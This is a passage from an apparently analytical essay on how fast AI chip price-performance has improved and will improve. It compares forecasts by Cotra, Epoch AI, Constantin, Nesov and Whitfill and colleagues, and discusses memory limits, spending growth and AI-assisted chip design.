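| 16-bit | A100 (2020) to GB300 (2025) | 2.5× | 3.8 years |
| Operations × bits | A100 (2020) to GB300 (2025) | 3.7× | 2.7 years |
| 16-bit, then 4-bit | P100 (2016) to GB300 (2025) | 129× | 1.3 years |

The P100 and the GB300 appear in two rows, at the same prices, and the doubling time is 2.0 years in one and 1.3 in the other. The starting year matters just as much. Starting in 2016 includes the arrival of matrix units, and starting in 2017 or 2020 leaves it out. (The A100's figure is a little uncertain because Epoch AI adjusts its price for inflation only from 2023. Adjusting from 2020 would shorten the doubling time to about 3.3 years.)

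Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on data-centre chips has nearly stopped getting cheaper, because Nvidia has been using the chip area for matrix units instead. Few AI developers still need this kind of arithmetic, so its price is a poor measure of how much computing they can buy.

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, is at the other extreme. It compares chips using the fastest number format on each. One version goes from 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second in 2016 to 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second in 2024, and the later figure also assumes that half the numbers are zero. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this is growth of 138 percent a year. They object to extrapolating the trend, even if it describes the past fairly, because numbers can't keep getting shorter.

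16-bit arithmetic with matrix units is the best of these baselines for forecasting AI computing, because it separates repeatable progress from the one-time gains of using shorter numbers. It understates developers' actual gains, since many moved to 8-bit numbers and some to 4-bit ones.

### Cotra's 2020 assumptions

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when developers could afford to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the economy. It compared the computing such a system might need, based partly on estimates for the human brain, with the computing developers could buy in each future year. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025 and that this number would double every 2.5 years, up to a maximum of 10²⁴.

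Cotra had considered the slowdown. In the draft passage that Epoch AI quotes, Cotra describes a doubling time of 2.5 years as slower than Moore's law but faster than the record from about 2008 to 2018, when doubling took three to four years. The forecast therefore assumed that progress would recover from a slow decade. The ceiling allowed for better transistors, more specialised chips and cheaper production, but it was so high that steady growth would not have reached it until about 2078, so it had no practical effect on forecasts for the next few decades.

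Cotra's figure counts all the operations a chip performs over its life, so checking it takes one more step:

Operations per dollar = peak speed × share of peak used × lifetime ÷ price

Cotra assumed that developers would use about a third of the peak speed and spread the price over two years (63 million seconds). For a B200, which Zheng and colleagues price at $40,000 for 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, that gives

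2.25 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓ × 6.3 × 10⁷ ÷ 40,000 = 1.2 × 10¹⁸

This is three times what Cotra expected for 2025, and about what the forecast implied for 2029. In 4-bit arithmetic, a GB300 gives about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, or 19 times the 2025 forecast. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an H100 gives 5 × 10¹⁶, about an eighth of the 2025 forecast. Converting to Cotra's 2020 dollars would raise all three figures by about a quarter, and adding the cost of servers and electricity would lower them.

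The error in Cotra's 16-bit forecast came mostly from its starting point. At 2.5 years per doubling, 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 implies 10¹⁷ in 2020, but the A100, released that year, already provided about 5 × 10¹⁷. Growth after 2020 was slower than Cotra assumed, with a doubling time close to the earlier three to four years, which Cotra had expected to shorten.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, says Cotra's hardware price forecast was pretty close. That is fair for a model that spans many orders of magnitude, though the two errors partly cancelled out. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, the hardware price path was a guess, and most of the work went into estimating how much computing was needed. The 2026 review also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who criticised the model for using a single fixed halving time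 for the price of computing. A range of values that changed over time would have shown more uncertainty.

Experienced forecasters in a 2022 tournament expected slower progress. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* converts their median answers about future hardware prices into Cotra's terms, giving an implied doubling time of 4.1 years. The table applies each forecaster's rate to the five years from 2020, although only some of the rates were meant for that period.

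| Forecast | Doubling time | Implied gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | 2.5 years | 4.0× |
| Epoch AI (2022), all GPUs | 2.46 years | 4.1× |
| Epoch AI (2022), machine-learning GPUs | 2.07 years | 5.3× |
| Tournament forecasters (2022) | 4.1 years | 2.3× |
| Actual, 16-bit | 3.8 years | 2.5× |
| Actual, operations × bits | 2.7 years | 3.7× |

The tournament forecasts were the most accurate when the number format is held fixed, while Cotra's forecast and the all-GPU trend were the most accurate when operations on shorter numbers are counted in proportion to the numbers' length. One five-year comparison between two chips can't establish who understood the hardware better, but it does show that scoring these forecasts requires choosing a number format first.

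### Capping the trend at a physical limit

A second model that Epoch AI published in 2022 allows for the end of shrinking. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* uses data on 1,948 GPUs to relate speed to the number of cores (small arithmetic units) and the process size, which is the number in the node's name, in nanometres:

log₁₀(operations per second) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

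The model then extends both quantities. On average, the number of cores grew 29 percent a year and the process size shrank 14 percent. The process size stops shrinking at a limit that varies between simulations, mostly from 0.7 to 3 nanometres. Designers can still add cores by giving each one fewer transistors, until a core has too few to work well. Across 1,000 simulations, the median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. The fastest GPUs levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ ordinary 32-bit operations per second.

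Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* also attributes GPU progress mainly to smaller transistors and more cores, and uses physics to estimate the point at which transistors can't shrink further.

The weakest part of Epoch AI's model is its measure of process size. The model uses a physical length, close to the size of a silicon atom, as the limit on shrinking, but compares it with the names of manufacturing processes. Intel's 18A process would count as 1.8 nanometres, in the middle of the range where shrinking is supposed to end, although its gates are 50 nanometres apart. Epoch AI knew that the names were not real dimensions but used them because they had closely followed the transistor's smallest dimension in the past. Because manufacturers choose the names, the predicted date depends partly on marketing.

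The model also assumes that shrinking continues at its old pace and then stops. If process size were a physical length, shrinking it by 14 percent a year would double density every 2.4 years until around 2030. Since 2020, TSMC's logic density has taken more than twice that long to double. The slowdown came earlier and more gradually than the model predicted, a possibility Epoch AI had listed among the model's limitations.

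The predicted ceiling has held so far for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is what the model covers. The fastest chip in Epoch AI's 2023 data, Nvidia's L40, reached 9 × 10¹³ of these operations per second, just below the predicted range. The model leaves out 16-bit arithmetic with matrix units, in which the H100 had already reached the top of the range in 2022. Blackwell Ultra reaches 15 times that level in 4-bit arithmetic. The ceiling was therefore not a limit on AI chips, which passed it in lower-precision arithmetic well before the predicted date.

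Epoch AI also converts the ceiling into 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, but this seems to be a mistake. A GPU running at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second performs that many operations in total over three years, and the total still has to be divided by the GPU's price. At $10,000 per GPU, the ceiling would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per dollar, roughly what buyers already get in 16-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. That is at least 100,000 times lower than Cotra's ceiling, so the two models differ far more than the published numbers suggest. *Predicting GPU performance* was originally meant to forecast performance per dollar, but prices proved too hard to estimate, according to a discussion of the paper.

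### Forecasting each source of progress separately

A component model gives each source of progress its own growth rate and multiplies them:

Performance per dollar = density × area × clock speed × operations per transistor per cycle ÷ price

A slowdown in Moore's law then lowers the density term, while gains from the other terms can continue or run out independently. This is the only one of the three methods that can represent what happened after 2020, when density growth slowed and designers gained from larger packages and numbers with fewer bits.

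Forecasts of computing cost are weakest in estimating gains from architecture. A forecaster can be right about manufacturing and still miss most of the total gain, as Keckler did in 2011. New nodes alone now add only a few percent a year to performance per dollar, so any forecast of much faster improvement still depends on guessing future inventions.

A testable forecast from late 2021 gave a 65 percent chance that standard AI chips would perform about 10 times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10 percent chance of about 100 times as many. The tenfold gain would combine a factor of 2 from manufacturing with a factor of 5 from better matrix units.

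Zheng and colleagues put the energy of a 16-bit operation at 1.28 picojoules for the A100 of 2020 and 0.44 for the B200 of 2024, a 2.9-fold improvement in four years. Four more years at that rate would bring the total improvement to about 8.5-fold, slightly short of the forecast. But the author didn't specify a number format, and a 4-bit operation on Blackwell Ultra takes 0.09 picojoules, 14 times less than a 16-bit operation on the A100. By that count, the forecast came true three years early.

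### The 2021 density analysis, graded by its author

The late-2021 analysis that found density doubling every 2.5 years for half a century also made predictions about memory, which its author graded four years later. The author still considered the summary of past trends fairly solid, but the main mistake they admitted was not recognising how much the stall in SRAM would matter. The analysis had tracked the density of whole chips, which can keep rising as logic gets denser even after memory cells stop shrinking.

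The analysis was too pessimistic about DRAM, which it described as expensive and no longer scaling. The author later estimated a doubling per decade, which was already more progress than expected. Products have doubled in density every five to six years since 2016, so the original error was larger than the author's grade implies.

The analysis had also predicted that a new technology would replace DRAM, probably within the decade, citing Nantero's carbon nanotube memory as an example. After 3D XPoint failed, little more was heard of most of these technologies. The author concluded that new nanotechnologies have a very poor success rate, and that having ten candidates to replace DRAM had helped less than expected. The most ordinary solution usually succeeds, which in this case means shrinking DRAM a little further and later building it in layers.

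Some predictions remain hard to grade. The analysis predicted that AI performance would rise with transistor density, but performance has risen so much faster that the effect of density can't be detected. According to the analysis, it was also too early to judge predictions about stacking circuits in many layers.

The analysis used an industry roadmap's forecast of about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, 20 times the density of Nvidia's GPUs at the time. The highest published estimate for a current 2-nanometre-class node is 313 million. Even if TSMC's A14 improves on that by the planned 23 percent, it will reach about 385 million, less than two fifths of the forecast.

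The forecaster graded their own predictions, but fairly strictly. The two largest errors both came from assuming that past trends would continue, with logic improving quickly and DRAM slowly. In each case, the pace changed or had been misjudged. Cell areas published by manufacturers would have shown the slowdown in SRAM earlier than transistor counts did.

### The missing memory term

Forecasters leave out memory partly because they forecast peak operations per second, a property of the arithmetic units that more memory can't raise. Epoch AI tested memory size, memory clock speed and bandwidth in its limits model. Adding them and the processor's clock speed raised the share of variation explained only from 95.0 to 96.8 percent, and the version without them scored better on a statistical test that penalises extra variables. Memory had mostly grown along with the number of cores, so Epoch AI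 couldn't separate their effects with this data. This justifies leaving out memory, but only while the two grow together.

Models of AI progress also tend to measure AI's computing needs in operations. For example, the scaling law in Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* predicts a language model's error from its number of weights and the amount of training data. These two numbers determine how many operations a training run takes, so the forecaster needs only a price per operation to estimate its cost. This method works reasonably well for training but much less well for generating text, where memory is more often the limit.

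A commenter on *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* noted that the price of DRAM had been falling tenfold in about 14 years. At that rate, a dollar buys 18 percent more memory each year, while Cotra's assumption implies 32 percent more computing. The commenter accepted that DRAM had not been the limiting factor yet, but asked whether that would last. The gap is wider on AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity per dollar grew 9 percent a year and bandwidth per dollar 8 percent, compared with 41 percent for 16-bit arithmetic.

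The simplest memory term splits the cost of a chip in two. Memory made up 63 percent of component costs in late 2025. Suppose that each unit of work keeps needing the same amount of memory, that memory gets 12 percent cheaper each year, and that everything else gets 30 percent cheaper. After five years, the cost of a unit of work is

0.63 × 0.88⁵ + 0.37 × 0.70⁵ = 0.39

of its original level. That is a fall of 17 percent a year, with a halving time of 3.7 years. A model without the memory term would predict a fall of 30 percent a year and a halving time of 1.9 years. The 12 percent is generous for HBM, whose price has recently been rising.

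A realistic model would also need to forecast how much memory each unit of work requires. Developers can reduce that amount by compressing the stored context or using numbers with fewer bits, while longer contexts increase it. Buyers have also responded to shortages by adding bandwidth faster than arithmetic capacity, even though bandwidth per dollar has improved more slowly. A forecaster who assumed a fixed mix of chips would therefore have predicted too severe a bottleneck.

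Finally, forecasters need a record of useful work to test such a model against, and Epoch AI published its Inference Performance Index only in November 2026. One year is too short to fit a trend, but by that measure, capacity for AI agents grew faster over the past year than arithmetic capacity, so adding memory to a forecast does not always make it more pessimistic.

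## How much would slower chip progress slow AI?

Slower chip progress would slow AI only slightly as long as developers keep multiplying their spending, but much more once they stop. Cheaper computing accounts for only about a quarter of the yearly growth in the computation behind leading AI models, and larger budgets account for most of the rest. But budgets can't keep growing more than threefold a year for long. When they level off, developers will depend on better chips and algorithms, and improving algorithms partly depends on having more chips for experiments.

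### Hardware's share of the growth

The training compute of a model is the number of operations that its developer performs to train it. It grows by three routes:

Growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in training duration

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at 5-fold a year since 2020 and growth in training costs at 3.5-fold. Price-performance, which Epoch AI has tracked since 2023, grows 1.49-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, hardware's share of the growth is

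ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5 = 0.399 ÷ 1.609 = 25%

By the same calculation, spending's share is 78 percent. The hardware and spending shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2. That leaves no share for longer training runs, which Epoch AI also lists as a source of growth. If the cost figure covers only the chip time that a run uses, the spending term already includes longer runs, because they cost more. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for price-performance, 1.36 to 1.66, would put hardware's share between 19 and 31 percent.

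OpenAI's recent growth shows a similar split. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the company tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, and its computing power grew about 4-fold a year because its chips also became more efficient. Better efficiency therefore contributed a factor of about 1.33 a year, or about a fifth of the growth, though this measures efficiency per watt rather than per dollar.

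Observers noticed years ago that rising spending drove most of the growth in AI compute. *On AI and Compute* discusses a period when the compute in the largest AI projects doubled every 3.5 months, and cites Ryan Carey's point that compute per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly.

Suppose that price-performance grew only 1.2-fold a year. Nvidia's chips have improved at roughly that rate in 16-bit arithmetic since 2020, so it is realistic if designers can't shorten numbers any further. Training compute would still grow 3.5 × 1.2 = 4.2-fold a year. A thousandfold increase would take 4.8 years instead of 4.2, a delay of less than eight months.

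Better chips matter more for the AI industry as a whole than for the largest training runs. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, spending on AI chips rose 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2024 and 1.6-fold from 2024 to 2025, while performance per dollar rose 1.23-fold and then 1.91-fold. Better chips supplied about 15 percent of the growth in computing power sold in 2024 and 57 percent in 2025, when buyers switched to Blackwell, or about a third over the two years together. A leading developer can grow faster than the industry by outbidding competitors for a larger share of the chips, but it can't increase its share indefinitely.

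### When spending stops growing

With a flat budget and a fixed training time, compute grows only as fast as price-performance. The table compares the two arithmetic rates with bandwidth per dollar, which Del Sozzo and colleagues found grows 8 percent a year.

| What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Total growth per year if spending grows 3.5-fold | Gain in ten years if spending is flat | Time for a tenfold gain if spending is flat |
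|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, current trend | 1.49× | 5.2× | 54× | 5.8 years |
| Arithmetic, slower progress | 1.2× | 4.2× | 6.2× | 12.6 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.08× | 3.8× | 2.2× | 30 years |

A fall from 1.49 to 1.2 matters little in the third column but changes the outcome completely in the fourth. The fall could be larger, since new manufacturing processes alone add only 3 to 9 percent a year to the performance per dollar of logic. If designers found no other improvements, performance per dollar would grow by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.4 in a decade.

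Growth in spending will probably slow gradually. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, and that each expansion takes longer than the last. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and at its growth rate of 2.2-fold a year it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

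On the delayed path, spending grows about 1.5-fold a year on average, so hardware price-performance would account for half of the growth in compute if it kept improving at its current pace. If it grew only 1.2-fold a year, the trillion-dollar cluster of 2035 would have about a ninth of the computing power it would have at the current pace.

Spending on compute has not slowed yet. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also expected that developers could keep training compute on its old trend for a year or two after growth in their total compute slowed, by using a larger share of their chips for training.

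The calculation so far treats spending and hardware as independent, but cheaper chips also give developers a reason to spend more. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models how much training compute would maximise a developer's profit as hardware and algorithms improve. It assumes that hardware efficiency grows 1.37-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Even then, the current 5-fold annual growth in compute exceeds the profit-maximising rate under most assumptions about demand. It is profitable only if buyers' willingness to pay for further improvements falls little as models get better. Slower hardware progress would make this growth even harder to justify, so it could slow AI by more than the direct loss of compute would.

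### Memory-limited inference

The cost of generating text with long contexts depends on memory bandwidth and capacity rather than arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that total memory bandwidth has grown 4.1-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 4.0 to 4.5. Bandwidth per dollar grew 1.08-fold a year, which accounts for only about 5 percent of that growth on a log scale. If bandwidth per dollar had not improved, the total would still have grown 3.8-fold a year.

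With a flat budget, bandwidth would grow 2.2-fold in a decade, and memory capacity would grow 2.4-fold at Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate of 9 percent a year. Arithmetic improves that much in about two years at its current pace. Bandwidth per dollar rose somewhat faster than the trend in the latest generation. GB300 has 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100 for about 1.6 times the price, a gain of roughly 14 percent a year. That rate would compound to 3.7-fold in a decade, but it predates the memory price rises of 2026.

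A further slowdown in chip progress would therefore harm memory-limited work less than training, because most of the slowdown in memory has already happened. Operators already depend on buying more memory, so they are more exposed if spending stops growing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to generate text with a fixed model grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens AI companies process has grown about 10-fold. With flat spending, capacity for long-context work would grow by perhaps 10 percent a year. AI companies would have to ration it by price, move users to smaller models, or find ways to use less memory per token.

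The comparison with demand is rough because token counts mix small models with large ones, and because a company can meet much of the growth with more efficient models.

### Constantin's forecast of limits by 2030

In *The Transistor Cliff* (June 2023), Constantin argued that hardware would soon constrain AI. Constantin expected transistors to stop shrinking by about 2030 because heat would make gates shorter than about 4 to 5 nanometres switch at random, and because the chief of the industry's roadmap expected lithography to reach its limit around 2029. Density growth did slow, but neither limit was the cause. By Constantin's own figures, the gates of a 3-nanometre process are still 16 to 18 nanometres long, well above the thermal limit.

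Constantin's calculation for memory was more alarming. DRAM bandwidth had grown 30-fold in 20 years, while arithmetic had become 90,000 times faster. If a six-month training run kept its chips busy 60 percent of the time, it spent about two and a half months moving data. Constantin calculated that if developers let that time double but no more, compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. The next jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would then come around 2040.

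Developers passed the 2040 limit within about two years. GPT-4's training took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's 2025 model, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 25 times as many.

The calculation treated the slow growth in memory device speed as a limit on the whole system. But developers bought more chips, each with its own memory, and Nvidia put more and faster HBM on each one. Constantin had considered HBM but doubted that it could grow much, because it cost about $120 per gigabyte, compared with $3 for ordinary DRAM, and stacks of more than 12 layers might overheat. Those concerns were reasonable, but AI companies were willing to pay for HBM.

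The article also noted that FlashAttention, a method for calculating attention with fewer reads and writes to memory, had tripled training speed on one older model. If such methods eased the memory limit tenfold or more, Constantin thought compute could grow 100- to 1,000-fold by 2030. That scenario is much closer to what has happened.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) gives a financial reason to expect a slowdown, which doesn't depend on any physical limit. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Its site at Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing speed of the GPT-4 system. That is growth of 3.55 times a year.

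Such a site costs $22–28 billion to build, including everything besides the chips. On the same trend, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

From 2022 to 2028, training systems would become about 2,000 times as powerful. If spending then stopped growing and price-performance continued to rise 1.4-fold a year, the next factor of 2,000 would take

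ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 = 22.6 years

and arrive around 2050. The hardware assumption matters a great deal here. At 1.49-fold a year the wait would be 19 years, and at 1.2-fold it would be 42.

Recent construction plans suggest that growth may slow before funding runs out. Epoch AI puts the largest known data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips in November 2026, and expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That is a little over 2-fold growth a year, compared with Nesov's 3.55-fold. Developers can still exceed the 2-fold rate by announcing larger sites or by training one model across several sites.

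Readers of Nesov's essay disputed the hardware term. One commenter divided growth in compute by supply instead of by money:

Growth in compute = operations per second per mm² × chip area produced × share of chips in the training run × training time

For the next three years, the commenter expected yearly factors of 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5, which multiply to 3.3, and no change in training time. After a slowdown, the share of chips would stop growing. For the long run, the commenter guessed 1.3 for chip production and 1.2 for hardware, or 1.56 a year combined. At that rate, the second factor of 2,000 takes 17 years instead of 22.6.

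The 1.35 for hardware combined growth in transistor density, about 1.25-fold a year, with improvements in Nvidia's designs, about 1.1-fold. The density figure looks too high now, because TSMC's logic density has grown only about 1.13-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, with the same gain from design, operations per square millimetre would grow about 1.24-fold a year, close to the commenter's own long-run guess.

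Nesov replied that the total supply of wafers doesn't determine what one company can afford. A larger supply helps a developer with a fixed budget only if it makes chips cheaper, and wafers are becoming more complicated to make. The two sides later came close to agreeing. Nesov allowed that the largest AI companies' investment might keep growing about 10 percent a year. Combined with price-performance improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, that would make the compute they can buy grow by a factor of 1.54 a year, which moves the date from 2050 to about 2045.

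Another commenter expected unusually fast gains until 2030 because Nvidia's profit margins would mostly disappear, cutting the cost of a data centre by 30 to 60 percent. Nesov calculated that even a 60 percent cut would save only 2.8 of the 22.5 years. At Epoch AI's prices, Google's TPU v6e chip provides 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as GB300, largely because its price doesn't include Nvidia's profit. A one-time gain of that size equals about two years of hardware progress at 1.49-fold a year, or five years if progress slows to 1.2-fold.

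A more pessimistic possibility is that weaker growth in AI spending could itself slow chip progress. Chip companies pay for research out of revenue, and AI now provides much of that revenue. If spending on AI chips stopped growing, research budgets would too, even though each new process costs more to develop than the last. Price-performance could then improve more slowly just when AI developers needed the gains most. Nesov thought the large investments of the 2020s might still pay off in the 2030s, because advances in chipmaking take many years to reach production.

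### Can algorithms make up for slower chips?

The usual reply to these arguments is that developers learn to do more with the same chips. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* assumes that algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result 3-fold a year. With that factor included, training progresses 3.5 × 1.49 × 3 = 15.6-fold a year. If hardware improved 1.2-fold a year instead of 1.49-fold, the total would fall to 12.6-fold. With flat spending, the figures are 4.5 and 3.6, so progress would still be rapid in either case.

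Better algorithms also account for most of the fall in the price of using AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that hardware lowers the price of a fixed score on science, mathematics and programming tests by about 1.3-fold a year and algorithms lower it by 3-fold, which makes hardware's share about a fifth. On some tests the price has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but those figures also include changes in profit margins and extra training that makes models cheaper to run.

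Some estimates of algorithmic progress are far higher. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, and finds 44-fold a year in one check of its result. A company can use this rate to estimate how soon it can copy the leaders cheaply, but it is a poor measure of how fast the leaders themselves advance, because followers can learn from models that already exist. By contrast, *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that running the best available models on standard tests costs 3 to 18 times as much each year.

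The weakness in the reply is that finding better algorithms takes compute as well. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what follows if it takes nothing else. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time, counted in the hours a human would need. Their argument has three steps:

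- Time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
- Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and new ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs exponentially growing compute.
- If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency halves too, and so does that of time horizons.

From 2019 to 2025, AI time horizons (the length of tasks that models can complete) doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate. If the two stay linked and spending stays flat, time horizons would double every 1.7 years with price-performance growing 1.49-fold a year, or every 3.8 years with 1.2-fold growth. A thousandfold increase in task length would then take 17 or 38 years, compared with about six on the old trend. If spending keeps growing at its recent rate, the slower hardware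 growth would lengthen the doubling time only from seven months to between eight and nine.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers used the same algorithms with different amounts of compute. The logarithm of time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests. They call this limited evidence because it comes from only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top. The test also does not cover the assumption that experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress.

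That assumption is probably too strong. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's trend for training compute shows no comparable jump. So new methods can change the pace by themselves, at least for a while. AI could also do more of the research. *Data Insights* reports that the market value of OpenAI researchers' coding agent use was recently doubling about every month. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately leave out the possibility that AI researchers improve AI without more compute. But coding agents run on the same chips as the experiments, so a chip shortage would slow them too.

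Any slowdown in AI would also lag behind the slowdown in compute. Someone replying to Nesov estimated that if AI companies stopped adding chips and staff today, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its present rate, because researchers would find better uses for what they had. If compute growth slowed around 2029, the effect on AI systems might therefore not be obvious until 2031 or 2032.

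### Hardware assumptions in current forecasts

Recent forecasts and models of AI progress mostly use a single constant rate for hardware.

| Work | Hardware gain per year | The same rate over ten years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 1.3× | 14× | Hardware supplies about a fifth of the fall in the price of fixed capability |
| *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* | 1.37× | 23× | Present growth in compute is near the upper limit of what is profitable |
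| Nesov | 1.4× | 29× | The next 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Average of 2018–2025 | – | Agents that do month-long tasks arrive in 2033 instead of 2029 |

Small differences between the rates compound, so over ten years the largest gives twice as much compute per dollar as the smallest, and Epoch AI's latest figure of 1.49 gives nearly four times as much as the smallest. None of these works derives its rate from transistor density or memory prices.

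Whitfill and colleagues base their projected delay on OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028. The delay is longer for harder milestones because AI reaches them after the slowdown begins. Agents that complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than on the simple trend. The projection assumes that operations per dollar keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate, so slower chip progress would lengthen the delays.

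### Could AI speed up chipmaking?

If AI helped engineers build better chips, and better chips made AI more capable, progress in each could speed up the other. How soon this matters depends on which part of chipmaking AI improves.

Design has the shortest delay. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's upcoming AI chips. AlphaEvolve also sped up a key routine in training Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut total training time by about 1 percent. These gains are useful but small compared with a trend of 49 percent a year. They would matter more if hardware progress slowed. If AI-assisted design raised the growth in price-performance from 1.2-fold to 1.3-fold a year, the ten-year gain would rise from about 6-fold to about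 14-fold.

Manufacturing takes much longer. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts". At that pace, a process that AI helped invent at the start of 2027 would reach high-volume production between 2032 and 2034.

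Faster research would remove only part of that time. SemiWiki quotes Wei as saying that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. Even if AI could invent the process instantly, those three to five years would remain. Wei was responding to questions about Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, and has an interest in telling newcomers that they can't catch up quickly. But Epoch AI's separate estimate for a new leading-edge factory is similar, at four to five years.

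Improving existing factories is faster. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months to get equipment, most of it from the Dutch company ASML. TSMC is already converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. Better control of machines already running could raise yields even sooner, which would lower the cost of large AI dies without increasing density.

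Companies in a hurry can also build much faster than usual. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects typically take one to two years. Epoch AI says that robots and AI planning might shorten lead times further, but calls this very speculative and doesn't expect it to prevent a slowdown in compute growth. A chip factory is harder to speed up than a data centre, because after the building is finished, engineers still have to get thousands of process steps to work together, and each test wafer takes months to go through them.
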